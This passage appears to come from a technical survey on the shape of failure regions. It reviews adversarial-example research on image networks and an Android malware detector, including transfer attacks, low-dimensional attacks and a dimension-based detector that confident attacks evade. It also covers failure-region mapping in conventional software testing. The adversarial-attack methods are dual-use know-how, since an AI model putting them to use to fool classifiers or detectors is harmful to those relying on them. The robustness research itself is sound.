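The local failure rate also depends on how the tester found the failure. An attack that minimizes the change to the input stops just inside the failure region, whereas one that takes a longer step lands deeper in the same region, where the local rate is higher. Rates are therefore comparable only between failures found in the same way. The tester also needs enough copies to detect a low rate. If none of 100 copies fails, the rule of three puts the local failure rate below 3%, which would not exclude the corner in the table.

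### Counting directions that lead to failure

Random noise mixes all directions together, so it can miss a region that is wide in some directions and thin in others. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) instead counted how many perpendicular directions lead from one image to a failure.

Their method uses the gradient g of the loss, a score that rises as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A step of length ε in another direction raises the loss by about ε times the part of g that lies along that direction. If a failure requires a rise of γ, the direction must keep at least a share a = γ/(ε‖g‖) of the gradient's length ‖g‖. (The paper prints this ratio upside down.)

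If the gradient g has a component of at least a‖g‖ along each of k mutually perpendicular directions, then k is at most 1/a². By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared components add up to at most ‖g‖², so ka²‖g‖² cannot exceed ‖g‖². Rotating the directions until g makes the same angle with all of them reaches this limit. For example, if a is 0.15, k can be at most 44. The number of directions also cannot exceed the number of pixel values, which is the dimension of the input space.

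Tramèr and colleagues did not know the required rise γ, so they tried several values and kept the set of directions with the most actual misclassifications. They allowed changes of length up to 5 on MNIST images. They then tested the same changed images on a second network to see whether the failures transferred.

| Pair of networks | Directions that fool the first | Directions that also fool the second | Random points in the spanned space that fool the first | The same for the second |
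|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

The spanned space consists of all combinations of the directions found for an image. The high failure rates in this space show that failures also occur between the individual directions. The evidence is weaker for the convolutional networks, where few directions transferred.

The number of directions largely measures how close the boundary is compared with ε, the length of the allowed change, and is not the number of dimensions of the failure region. For a half-space at distance D from the image, a equals D/ε, so the count is about (ε/D)². With ε = 5 and D = 0.75, this gives 44 directions, although the half-space extends in all 784 dimensions. Doubling ε would quadruple the count for the same model.

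The paper does not specify how the team drew the random points, which affects how informative the 99% is. If they combined the directions using only positive weights, a single flat boundary would give 100%, because every direction moves towards it. If the weights could also be negative, a flat boundary would give at most 50%, because reversing a change that crosses the boundary leads away from it. In that case, 99% would mean that failures lie on opposite sides of the image.

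The count also depends heavily on the search method. On the fully connected network, Tramèr and colleagues tried another method that searches only the area around an image where the network is exactly linear. It found an average of 2.58 directions instead of 44.28. This method gives a stronger guarantee, because every weighted average of the changes it finds must also make the network fail.

This kind of count also works for discrete inputs. The team studied a detector of malicious Android programs that describes each program by 1,000 yes-or-no features. They looked for separate groups of up to ten features that would change the detector's classification if reversed. They found an average of 42 such groups per program, 22 of which also fooled a second detector. Reversing ten random features caused no more errors than usual, so random sampling around a program would have missed these failures.

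When Paiton and colleagues search for directions one after another, a single flat boundary gives only one direction rather than a high count. Their searches also keep pixel values within the valid range while keeping the changes perpendicular. Tramèr and colleagues clip invalid values afterwards, so their changes may no longer be exactly perpendicular.

With this stricter method, a change of length 0.5 reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to zero along each of the first ten directions. At length 0.25, accuracy was 1.9% along the first direction and 10.5% along the tenth. An adversarially trained network still had an accuracy of 65% along the first direction and 87% along the tenth at length 0.5.

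Adversarial training also increased the variety of wrong labels near an image for eight of the ten classes. The failures around one image may therefore belong to several decision regions. Whether they count as one failure region depends on whether the tester groups all wrong answers together or separates them by label.

### Attacks that can change only part of the input

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, tested attacks restricted to a random selection of directions on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, the attack could use only randomly chosen pixel values or random perpendicular directions. Its success rate fell sharply only when it had less than about 10% of the dimensions available. If failures were isolated points, an attack restricted in this way would almost certainly miss them.

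A flat boundary explains this result. If an attacker can use only k random directions out of n, these retain about k/n of the gradient's squared length, or √(k/n) of its length. The attacker therefore needs a change √(n/k) times as long to reach the same boundary, which is 3.2 times as long with a tenth of the dimensions. When Godfrey and colleagues rescaled the allowed length by this factor, the success curves for different numbers of dimensions almost coincided. If the limit applies to the largest change in any one pixel value instead of the total length, the factor is n/k, so an attacker with a tenth of the pixel values needs changes ten times as large.

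Success at a given number of dimensions depends on the attack and on how large a change it is allowed to make, so the 10% threshold is not a fixed property of networks. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) cites an attack that succeeded on more than 98.6% of ImageNet images by changing as few as 1,665 random values out of about 150,000, or about 1%.

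Dohmatob and colleagues also prove lower bounds on how many inputs an attacker can push across a flat or gently curved boundary by changing them only in certain directions. The bound is higher when those directions retain more of the gradient and when more inputs lie close to the boundary. If the boundary is flat and all the available directions are perpendicular to the gradient, no change in those directions reaches it, however large. A tester who varies the wrong features may therefore find no failures even when a broad region of them lies nearby.

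The choice of directions has a large effect. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) describes a way to calculate a small set of relevant directions from a network's structure at a given input. Removing these directions from adversarial changes reduced the attack success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 25.42%. The experiment altered existing attacks, so a new search among the remaining directions might have found more failures.

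### Estimating dimensions from neighbouring data

Local intrinsic dimensionality describes the space around a failure without running the model on altered copies. Let F(r) be the share of data points within distance r of an input. Local intrinsic dimensionality is the limit of rF′(r)/F(r) as r shrinks to zero, where F′(r) is the rate at which F grows with distance. If the data fill m dimensions evenly around the input, F(r) grows in proportion to rᵐ, as the volume of a ball does. Doubling the distance then multiplies the expected number of neighbours by 2ᵐ, and the local intrinsic dimensionality is m.

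Ma and colleagues estimated it from the distances r₁ to rₖ between an input and its k nearest neighbours:

estimated dimension = −1 / (average of ln(rᵢ/rₖ)).

Neighbours at distances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1 give an estimated dimension of 1.0. Distances of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 give 3.5, because more of the neighbours lie near the outer edge, as they do in spaces with more dimensions.

Ordinary images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels would allow. Ma and colleagues reasoned that an adversarial change moves an image off this thin set of natural images, so that its neighbours come from several parts of the data and together span more dimensions. They estimated this number of dimensions in every layer of a network, using the layer's activations instead of pixel values, and then trained a simple detector to distinguish adversarial images from ordinary and noisy ones.

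On CIFAR-10, the detector ranked a random image from the strongest attack tested above a random non-adversarial one 98.9% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the simplest attack. A detector trained only on the simplest attack still scored 93.3% on the strongest, which the team took as a sign that different attacks lead to regions with similar dimensional properties.

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* that the results depended strongly on a setting that controls how confident the network must be in its wrong answer. For the strongest attack in the earlier study, the detector caught 89% of CIFAR-10 failures at the lowest confidence setting but only 40% at the highest, even when they trained it on the same attack with the same setting. Training on a mixture of settings gave worse results, and the detection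 rate was below 45% in every case.

This is a serious problem for using the measure to judge how broad a region is. Confident failures usually lie further behind the boundary, where the local failure rate should be higher. If the estimate reflected the region's breadth, these failures should not have become harder to recognise.

The detector also performed poorly on failures transferred from another network. On MNIST, one attack at the highest confidence setting fooled the second network about 98% of the time, and the detector caught only 31% of these images. On CIFAR-10, it caught only 1% of the images at the lowest setting, but this result is less informative because the second network classified 96% of those images correctly, so there were few failures to detect.

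A more basic problem with interpreting the estimate as the dimension of a failure region is that the neighbours are ordinary data points, so their distances from the failure don't show which points in between also fail.

Small samples are also unsuitable for measuring high dimensions. Ma and colleagues used 20 or 30 neighbours from groups of 100 images, which can be enough for a useful detector but not for a reliable estimate of the dimension. Salvatore and colleagues had the same problem with a related method that uses each sample's two nearest neighbours. It gave a lower limit of about 500 dimensions for regions that had about 3,060 by another measure. They note that the method underestimates the dimension unless the number of samples grows exponentially with it.

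### Beyond the sampled neighbourhood

A high failure rate around one known failure is compatible with almost any failure probability around the original image. If a point lies on a flat boundary, half of its noisy copies fail, even if noise around the original image rarely reaches that boundary. Both sides of the early dispute could therefore be partly right.

A tester also cannot find the full extent of a region by increasing the noise. Noisier copies cover a wider area, but fewer of them are recognisable, and eventually the correct label no longer applies. A falling failure rate shows that the copies are leaving the region in some directions, but the region may continue indefinitely in others, as with the corner in the table.

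Failures near the starting point can also be irrelevant to real use. Cameras do not add independent noise to every pixel value the way these experiments do. Tramèr and colleagues did not check that the altered Android programs stayed malicious or harmless, so some changes they counted as failures might not correspond to any useful program, or might correspond to one that the detector was right to reclassify.

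Finally, sampling around one failure gives no information about regions the samples do not reach. In the earlier example of two discs, sampling around a failure in one disc gives practically the same local failure rate whether or not the other disc exists, and whether or not a thread of failures joins them.

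## Experiments that join inputs by paths and surfaces

A tester can check whether two known failures belong to the same region by looking for a path between them. The tester runs the model on a series of closely spaced inputs that leads from one failure to the other. If the model fails on every input, the two failures are connected, at least at the spacing tested.

Most researchers who have built such paths worked with decision regions instead of failure sets. A decision region contains all inputs that a classifier gives the same label, rightly or wrongly. The decision region for "goose", for example, contains photographs of geese and any other images that the classifier mislabels as geese. Only the mislabeled images are failures, so a path can stay inside the decision region and still leave the failure set.

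### Repairing a straight line

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, tested whether CaffeNet, an early network for ImageNet photographs, has one large decision region per label or many small ones. Their algorithm starts with two inputs that have the same label:

1. Take the midpoint of the straight line between them, which is the average of the two images.
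2. If the network gives the midpoint a different label, apply the smallest change that restores the shared label.
3. Draw straight lines from the midpoint to both inputs and check the label at points sampled along them.
4. If any sampled point has a different label, repeat the procedure on each half.

They ran the algorithm on 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs. In another 1,000 pairs, one image was an adversarial example made from a photograph of a different class, and in a third set of 1,000, one image was random noise altered to receive the other image's label. The algorithm found a path every time, and the paths were nearly straight.

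Step 2 is an adversarial attack, because it searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen label. If a tiny change can give almost any image almost any label, the algorithm can repair nearly every midpoint. Its success is therefore partly another sign that each decision region passes close to most images. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) used a similar method on GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*. Their repairs changed pixel values by at most 1% to 5% of the image's maximum.

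For many pairs of inputs, the straight path between them needs no repair. Fawzi and colleagues found that random mixtures of two images with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually did not. A convex region contains every mixture of its points, so these regions are not convex.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, studied straight lines between inputs to a small network that tells ships from planes. Of the lines between correctly classified test images of ships, 89% stayed within the "ship" region. The least connected ship image had such lines to 220 others, and chains of these lines joined every pair.

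The first two figures are enough to prove that all the ships are connected. If they formed separate groups, each group would contain at least 221 ships. With 1,000 ships in the test set, at least a third of all lines would then run between groups and leave the region, but only 11% did. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also based the spacing of their test points on a limit on how fast the network's output can change, so a line is unlikely to have left the region unnoticed. But all the ships were correctly classified, so the result is not directly about failures.

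A straight line from an ordinary image to an adversarial example is much less likely to stay in the region than a line between two ordinary images. Vrabel and colleagues compared 5,000 pairs of ordinary images with 5,000 pairs containing one ordinary image and one adversarial example. For each pair they recorded the highest loss on the straight line, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the shared label. The median was 1.79 for the ordinary pairs, a probability of about 17%, and 5.99 for the adversarial pairs, a probability of about 0.25%.

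In every case they tried, they found a path around these barriers by repairing it several times, and the loss stayed low along that path. A barrier on the straight line therefore does not show that two inputs lie in separate regions.

### Straight paths that end in failures

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, built paths that lead from a correctly labelled image into failures. Their algorithm, Level Set Traversal, starts at a source image, such as a goose, and moves towards a target image from another class, such as a terrier. At each step it calculates the gradient g, the direction in which confidence in the label "goose" falls fastest. If Δ is the difference between the target and the current image, the algorithm removes the part of Δ that lies along g:

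Δ⊥ = Δ − g (g·Δ)/‖g‖².

A small step along Δ⊥ brings the image closer to the terrier and hardly changes the confidence. A small correction directly against g then makes up for any confidence lost because the network is not exactly linear. The algorithm stops if confidence falls too far below its starting value.

The team ran this on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with five random targets for each. For an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a widely used network, the final images differed from their targets by about 0.008 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, or two of the 256 brightness levels. A person would see a terrier, but the network labelled the image "goose" with high confidence. Its confidence in the source's label averaged 0.96 along the straight line from the final image back to the source, compared with 0.99 for the source itself.

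The connected area these lines cover is mostly failures. Each line starts at a real image of a goose, but the images look more and more like a terrier towards the other end. The exact share of failures is a matter of judgement, because an even blend of a goose and a terrier has no single correct label.

The region is star-shaped, with the correctly labelled goose at its centre and lines running out to many different targets. To measure how much of the space between these lines is also in the region, Balasubramanian and colleagues tested triangles with the source at one corner and two of the final images at the others. They calculated the share of each triangle where confidence was at most 0.1 below the source's.

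| Network | Training | Average share of the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 51% |
| ResNet-50 | adversarial | 79% |
| DeiT-S | ordinary | 67% |
| DeiT-S | adversarial | 43% |

The side of the triangle opposite the source joins two failures directly. If the model had high confidence across the whole triangle, the failures would be connected without a detour through the real goose. The ordinary ResNet-50 has high confidence in only about half the triangle on average, which doesn't show whether its failures are connected this way.

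The final images also lie very close to the boundary of the region. Confidence drops rapidly if the line from the source continues even slightly past the final image. The lines are therefore good evidence of how far the region extends, but weak evidence that it is thick at the far end.

Most failures do not lie on such lines. In the same study, Balasubramanian and colleagues made ordinary adversarial examples for 1,000 pairs of images and followed the straight line from each example to a real image of the class the network had mistaken it for. The median confidence fell almost to zero along these lines. Whether a straight path exists therefore depends on how the tester found the failure.

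### Filling loops with surfaces

Two inputs can lie in the same region even if it has a hole. One way to look for holes is to draw a closed loop inside the region and try to fill it with a surface that also stays inside. If every loop can be filled, mathematicians call the region simply connected.

Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, ran this test on image networks. They took four images with the same predicted label, joined them into a loop with the path algorithm of Fawzi and colleagues, and stretched a surface across it. Their procedure divides the surface into patches and checks each one:

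- It accepts a patch less than half a brightness level across, averaged over all pixel values, if its four corners have the right label.
- It accepts a larger patch if every point on a grid across it has the right label.
- It splits any other patch into four and pushes new corners with the wrong label back into the region.

If unaccepted patches remain at the limit of 14 levels of splitting, the loop counts as unresolved.

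Swaminathan and Akgün tested six ImageNet networks, using one loop for each of the 1,000 labels in each network. The procedure filled all 6,000 loops, as well as all 2,000 loops in two networks trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs with 100 classes.

The researchers then tested untrained networks with random weights. One gave all 10,000 test images the same label, so they subtracted the average score for each label to obtain a variety of regions. In these adjusted networks, the procedure filled 877 of 1,520 loops. The other 643 may have fillings that it did not find. The surfaces it tried first had the right label at 7% of the sampled points, compared with 82% in the trained networks. The adjustment changes the regions, so the comparison with trained networks does not isolate the effect of training.

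In tests on an artificial region with a known hole, the procedure detected the hole, by failing to fill the loop around it, when the hole's radius was at least half a brightness level. It missed holes with a radius of a quarter of a level or less. A closer check of two accepted surfaces found the wrong label at six of 8,450 points, all in patches accepted because they were small. The perfect results apply to only one resolution. At three others, 13 of 588 attempts failed because the procedure could not repair a point.

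A region in which every loop can be filled may still contain isolated failures. Suppose the model gives another label to a small ball of inputs inside the "goose" region. In three or more dimensions, a surface can bend around the ball, so every loop can still be filled. The hole in the artificial region blocked the surface only because the hole extended through all 3,070 other dimensions. The procedure is also designed to avoid isolated failures, since it moves points with the wrong label until they have the right one.

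### Network shapes that force connection

For some networks, mathematicians can prove that decision regions are connected without testing any inputs. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, showed that every decision region is connected if a network meets three conditions:

- The first hidden layer has no more units than the input has values, and no later hidden layer is wider than the one before it.
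- The activation function, which each hidden unit applies to its signal, is continuous, always increasing and can produce any real number.
- The weight matrices of the hidden layers have full rank, so no layer loses more information than its width requires.

The proof works backwards from the output. The signals in the last hidden layer that lead to a given label satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so they form a convex and therefore connected set. Reversing an activation function of this kind moves the points of the set continuously, and reversing the weights stretches the set and extends it in any directions that the layer ignores. Both steps keep the set connected, so repeating them for each layer leads back to a connected set of inputs. The argument fails for a layer that is wider than the one before, because its signals fill only a lower-dimensional slice of the available space, and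 the part of a connected set that lies in this slice can be disconnected.

Nguyen and colleagues also gave examples of networks that break one of the conditions and have disconnected regions. One uses ReLU, a common activation function that is not always increasing because it replaces negative signals with zero. In another, one hidden layer with three units was enough to disconnect the regions for two-dimensional inputs. The theorem does not cover ResNet-50, which uses ReLU and whose first layer turns about 150,000 input values into about 800,000 signals.

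Forcing all the inputs in a class to be connected can create failures. Nguyen and colleagues trained a network to separate nearly upright copies of a handwritten 1 from copies tilted by 15 to 20 degrees in either direction. The network met the theorem's conditions, so its "tilted" region had to connect the left-tilted copies to the right-tilted ones, although the upright copies lie between them. The team found a path through a slightly altered upright digit, and the network labelled every image they sampled along it "tilted". The theorem guarantees that a connection exists but not where it runs, so the evidence that this one passes through failures comes from the experiment.

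Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, proved a weaker result that also covers ReLU. If no layer is wider than the input, every separate part of a decision region extends to infinity. Such a network cannot label a small, enclosed region of inputs differently from everything around it, which rules out one simple form of isolated failure. The network can still fail on a thin region that extends to infinity.

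Beise and colleagues also showed that a narrow network's region can consist of separate pieces within a limited range of inputs. This matters for images because two pieces might join only through pixel values that no real image can have.

### From decision regions to failure sets

A connected decision region can contain several separate failure regions. Suppose a network labels every point in a long strip "goose", but only the points in the middle third are really geese. The strip is connected, but its failures lie at the two ends, and every path through the strip from one end to the other crosses the correctly labelled middle. The star found by Level Set Traversal may have the same structure, because removing the real geese from its centre could disconnect the failures along its different lines.

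Two failures with different wrong labels lie in different decision regions, but they can still belong to the same failure region if those decision regions touch. To check this, a tester has to judge whether the model's answer is wrong at each point on the path between them, not just whether the label stays the same.

Path experiments are also poor at counting regions. They can show that two apparent regions are one, but an unsuccessful search may have missed an existing path. They also can't detect regions that contain neither endpoint. Fawzi and colleagues connected all 1,000 of their random pairs of ordinary photographs. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of such pairs could still be unconnected. About 0.15% of photographs could therefore lie outside the main region for their label, in any number of separate regions.

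Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, counted regions only along lines and in other low-dimensional slices between training images, because counting them all can require too much computation. Across three network designs, the count along lines had a correlation of 0.93 with the gap between a network's training and test error. This makes the count useful for comparing networks, but it does not estimate the total number of regions, because a slice can split one region into several pieces and miss others.

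### Connection without breadth

A path between two failures may have almost no probability, like the thread between the two discs earlier. In high dimensions, the same can be true of a corridor that looks wide. Suppose a corridor of failures runs through an image, extending without limit in one direction and a distance h to either side in every perpendicular direction. If we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each value of the image, the share of noisy copies that stay in the corridor depends on the number of dimensions.

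| Distance h to either side | Share in 2 dimensions | Share in 3,072 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| s | 68% | about 10⁻⁵⁰⁹ |
| 2s | 95% | about 10⁻⁶² |
| 3s | 99.7% | 0.025% |

The same numbers give the local failure rate at any point along the middle of the corridor. A tester can therefore check whether a path runs through a broad region by adding noise to several points along it. Paiton and colleagues found that boundaries stay close to an image across large subspaces, which is evidence that failure regions are broad in this sense, but not that they are connected.

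High dimension may also make connection more likely. Vrabel and colleagues found a low-loss path between two artificial inputs even in an untrained network, and suggest an explanation from percolation theory, which studies how randomly placed cells join into clusters. They divide the input space into small cubes and assume that each cube's output is independent of the others. In higher dimensions each cube has more neighbours, so cubes with similar outputs are more likely to form a connected path. They present this as a conjecture, because the outputs of neighbouring cubes in a real network are correlated.

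The same reasoning shows that scattered failures can be connected. Suppose each pixel value has 256 levels and 1% of all possible CIFAR-10 images fail, chosen at random. Most images have around 6,000 neighbours that differ by one level in one value, and about 60 of these neighbours also fail. Almost all the failures then belong to a single connected region. Yet adding noise that moves an image by more than a few levels produces a failure only 1% of the time, whether or not the original image fails, so every failure in this region counts as isolated when judged by the local failure rate.

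Prompts have the same problem. If 1% of all 200-character strings failed at random, each failure would have about 188 failing neighbours one character away, and a chain of failing strings, each differing from the next by one character, would connect almost any two failures. Such a chain is therefore weak evidence of a broad weakness. On a map of prompts, adjacent cells that contain failures are also weak evidence unless most prompts within each cell fail.

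## Failure regions observed in faulty computer programs

Software engineers mapped failure regions decades before anyone studied adversarial examples. The programs they examined often had only a few numerical inputs, so they could plot the failures directly instead of inferring their shape from distances or paths. They mostly found broad, contiguous regions, and they could explain why a single programming mistake produces such a region.

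### Plotting the failures of two safety systems

Ammann and Knight examined faulty programs that decide whether to launch a missile. They described the failure regions as "locally continuous" at the resolution they scanned (quoted in Chen, Kuo and Liu, 2008, *Distributing test cases more evenly in adaptive random testing*).

Ammann and Knight had a practical reason to care about the size of these regions. In *Data Diversity* (1986), they proposed running the same program on several slightly different but logically equivalent inputs, then choosing among the results. This helps only if some of the alternative inputs fall outside the failure region, so it works best when the local failure rate is low.

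In *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, Bishop (1993) studied two programs that decide when to shut down a nuclear reactor. For each of 30 known faults, he started from one failing input and plotted 15 two-dimensional slices through it, one for each pair of six input variables. The failures were contiguous for all 30 faults, and their shapes were often angular and elongated.

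The slices can make a failure region look more probable than it is. One fault caused a failure on only one in 10,000 random inputs, but the failures completely filled some of its slices. The fault depended on only one or two input variables, so when Bishop held those at their failing values and varied two others, the program failed everywhere in the slice. The slices with the smallest failure areas therefore show which variables matter most.

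Bishop notes that the programs were fairly simple and that many of the faults were large and had been caught early by developers. Faults that survive into finished software may be different. Every slice also passed through a known failure, so the plots could easily miss separate regions elsewhere.

### Why one mistake produces a region

Bishop explains the regions by treating a program as a chain of functions. A typical mistake, such as a misplaced boundary between two calculations or a wrong value in a table, makes one function give wrong results over a continuous range of its inputs. The failure region contains every program input that gives this function a value in that range and produces an error that persists through the later functions.

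Suppose a program adds two inputs, x and y, and the next function goes wrong whenever the sum is between 10 and 11. The failure region is then a diagonal band, because pairs of inputs with the same sum lie on a diagonal line. Later steps can cut pieces off the band. If the program then takes the larger of the faulty result and some other value, the error disappears wherever the other value is large enough. Bishop calls this error masking, and it explains many of the straight edges and sharp corners in his plots.

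One mistake can also produce several disconnected regions. If the program squares x and goes wrong when the result is between 4 and 5, it fails for x between 2 and 2.24 and between −2.24 and −2. A single repair fixes both, so they count as one region under the definition of Frankl and colleagues, but as two if each region must be connected.

Ahmad (2014), in *New Strategies for Automated Random Testing*, found a more extreme case in a Java library that reads web pages. One method failed on every integer from −1 to −100, passed on −101, failed from −102 to −201, passed on −202, and so on. The method probably divides its input by 101 and uses the remainder as a position in a table, which would fail for every negative number except multiples of 101. If the pattern continues down to the lowest integer Java allows, this mistake creates about 21 million failure regions when neighbours must differ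 by one, but only one region when they can differ by two.

An engineer with access to the source code can sometimes work out a failure region without running the program. *A Library of Failure Regions* (Shimeall, 1991) does this for known faults in eight versions of a combat simulation. For each fault, it gives the conditions under which an input reaches the faulty code, produces a wrong internal value and carries the error through to the output. One version wrongly required every storm in the simulated weather to move in the positive direction along one axis, so the failure region includes every input with a storm moving the other way. *The identification of software failure regions* (Bolchoz, 1990) reports that doing this analysis by hand gets harder as programs and their input spaces grow.

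### Inputs that change slowly

A reactor's sensor readings change little from one program cycle to the next. Bishop simulated this with a random walk, in which every input moves by a small random step on each cycle.

If inputs are independent, the chance of failure on the next cycle does not depend on how long the program has run without failing. If they follow a random walk, a long run without failures suggests that they have drifted away from the failure region, so the chance of failure falls. The probability that a failure-free run lasts exactly n cycles was roughly proportional to n⁻ᵏ, with k between 1.2 and 1.8 for different faults. A simple model based on coin tossing gives k = 1.5. The chance of failure stops falling once the walk has had time to cross the whole input range, which takes about 100 cycles if each step is a tenth of the range.

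This makes a clean test record much less reassuring. In one of Bishop's simulations, the failure region filled 10% of the input space, and the inputs followed a random walk with steps of at most 3% of the range. Independent inputs would give an average of nine passes before the next failure. The random walk gave an average of more than 100, and after 100 passes the expected number of further passes rose to more than 1,000. A tester who treated 1,100 consecutive passes as independent would, by the rule of three, put the failure probability below 0.3%, although it was about 10%.

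Shape also matters more when inputs change slowly. A random walk enters a failure region by crossing its boundary, so the number of separate episodes of failure depends on the total length of boundary. The 10,000 dots described earlier have the same total area as the disc but 100 times the boundary length. If each step is much smaller than a dot, a user would see about 100 times as many episodes with the dots as with the disc, each about a hundredth as long.

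### Block, strip and point patterns

Chan and colleagues sorted failure sets into three patterns. *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) illustrates them for programs with two inputs. In a block pattern, the failures fill a compact area. In a strip pattern, they fill a long, narrow band. In a point pattern, they are scattered across the input space, singly or in tiny groups. Chan and colleagues held that blocks and strips are more common than points.

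Others doubted that anyone had properly measured whether failures cluster. Schneckenburger and Mayer published a first paper on typical failure patterns in 2007, and their project's page at Ulm University describes clustering as a common assumption that had "not yet been shown". Bishop's 30 faults came from two programs with the same specification, which is a narrow basis for a claim about software in general.

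Ahmad later tested 4,000 classes (units of code) from 106 open-source Java packages. His tool searched each class for about five seconds for an input that caused a crash, then tested the numbers around it. It found failures in 57 classes and labelled them as strips in 50 classes, points in three, a block in one and mixtures in three.

These labels indicate little about shape. Ahmad called up to five contiguous failures a point, six to 49 a block, and 50 or more a strip. In 47 of the 57 cases, the method took only one number as input, so a block and a strip could not differ in shape.

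The sample also favours large regions, because a five-second search finds them far more easily than small ones. Many of the methods crashed on every negative number, which is half of all possible inputs. Ahmad notes that his search favoured extreme values too. The study is good evidence that ordinary code contains very large failure regions, but it cannot show how common small or scattered ones are.

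### Spreading tests out to exploit clustering

Adaptive random testing is a way to find a first failure sooner when failures cluster. An input close to one that passed will probably pass too, so the tester spreads the tests out. Chen and colleagues describe a standard version:

1. Test a random input.
2. If it passes, generate ten random candidates.
3. Measure the distance from each candidate to the nearest input already tested.
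4. Test the candidate with the largest distance, and repeat from step 2 until a test fails.

The possible gain over random testing is limited. Huang and colleagues cite a result that a tester who knows the failure region's size, shape and orientation, but not its location, still needs at least half as many tests as random testing. Suppose the input space is divided into 1,000 equal blocks and the program fails throughout one of them. Random testing needs 1,000 tests on average to hit that block, while testing the blocks one at a time without repeats needs about 500. If the failures are scattered points, spreading the tests out has no clear advantage.

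The method also selects too many tests near the edges of the input space. Chen and colleagues measured this bias for programs with one to four inputs and found that it grew with the number of inputs. Whenever the method detected failures poorly, it also had a strong bias towards the edges.

### Tracing a region from one failure

Once a tester has found a failure, the next task is to find out how far its region extends. Huang and colleagues developed a method called Search for Boundary, which works as follows:

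1. Choose a direction and take a step from the known failure, as long as the whole input range.
2. If the new input passes, halve the step and move back towards the known failure. If it fails, move outwards again.
3. Stop after 20 tests in a row that find no new failing input, and keep the last failing input as a boundary point.
4. Repeat in other directions, then draw the smallest convex shape that contains all the boundary points.

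Every halving doubles the precision, so 20 halvings locate the boundary to within a millionth of the first step. The method assumes a single convex region. If the region has a dent, the estimated shape will include inputs that pass.

Huang and colleagues compared three ways to choose directions. The first uses only the two directions along each input's axis, or 2d directions for d inputs. The second adds a diagonal for each combination of signs, making 2d + 2ᵈ in total. The third keeps choosing new directions that differ as much as possible from those already used.

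Accuracy here is the estimated region's volume divided by the true region's volume. In simulations with two to four inputs, accuracy fell as the number of inputs grew and as the region became more elongated. When a region was 100 times as long as it was wide, the methods with fixed directions recovered all of it in the best orientations but less than 10% in the worst.

Estimating a failure region from its boundary points gets harder as the number of inputs grows. Suppose the region is a ball and the search starts at its centre. The boundary points found along the axes enclose 64% of the ball with two inputs, 32% with three, 14% with four and about 0.01% with ten. More boundary points improve the estimate, but the number required rises steeply with the number of inputs.

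The team also tested six short programs with faults they had inserted. For each program, at least one of the three versions recovered almost the whole failure region when given enough boundary points, but no version was best on all six. In a program with four inputs, where the failure depended on only one, the version that used only the axis directions recovered nearly the whole region with 2,000 boundary points, and the other versions recovered less.

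The computation took only about 0.6 seconds for 5,000 boundary points in that program. But the stopping rule requires at least 20 tests per boundary point, or 100,000 in total. Running them takes little time for a 49-line program, but would take a long time if each test required a long answer from a language model and a judgement of whether that answer is harmful.

*A Two-Stage Algorithm for Identifying Software Failure Regions* (Mao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents TS-FRI, an algorithm that reduces this effort. It first finds a few boundary points and uses them to estimate the region's centre. It then repeatedly divides the input space into equal parts to find more boundary points spread evenly around the region. Its accuracy at least matched the best of three rival algorithms and was up to ten times better. It took a quarter of their computing time and half as much effort to check for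 failures. If accuracy again means the share of the region recovered, a tenfold gain is possible only where a rival recovered a tenth of the region or less.

Neither algorithm can show how many other regions exist, which engineers can sometimes calculate for structures.

### Estimating what testing has not yet found

A random sample contains information about failures that have not yet appeared. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 random tests, sorts the failures into kinds, and finds that 12 kinds appeared exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next test produces a new kind of failure is 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

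To see why, suppose that any of the 1,000 tests could have come last. Twelve of them would have revealed a new kind of failure, because each of those 12 failed in a way that none of the other 999 tests did.

If kind i appears with probability pᵢ on each test, the expected number of kinds seen exactly once in n tests is the sum of n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all kinds. Dividing by n gives the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which equals the expected probability of meeting a new kind after n − 1 tests. With 12 kinds seen exactly once in 1,000 tests, the estimate has a standard error of at least 0.34 percentage points.

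*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought this estimate into software testing by comparing testers with ecologists. An ecologist who catches many species only once in a forest can expect to find more species there. In software, each test corresponds to a caught animal, and its species can be a kind of failure or the path the program takes through its code.

Böhme applied the idea to a fuzzer testing a program that reads images. A fuzzer automatically generates huge numbers of test inputs. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths through the program had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would follow a new path was about seven in a million. After a day, it was about 0.8 in a million.

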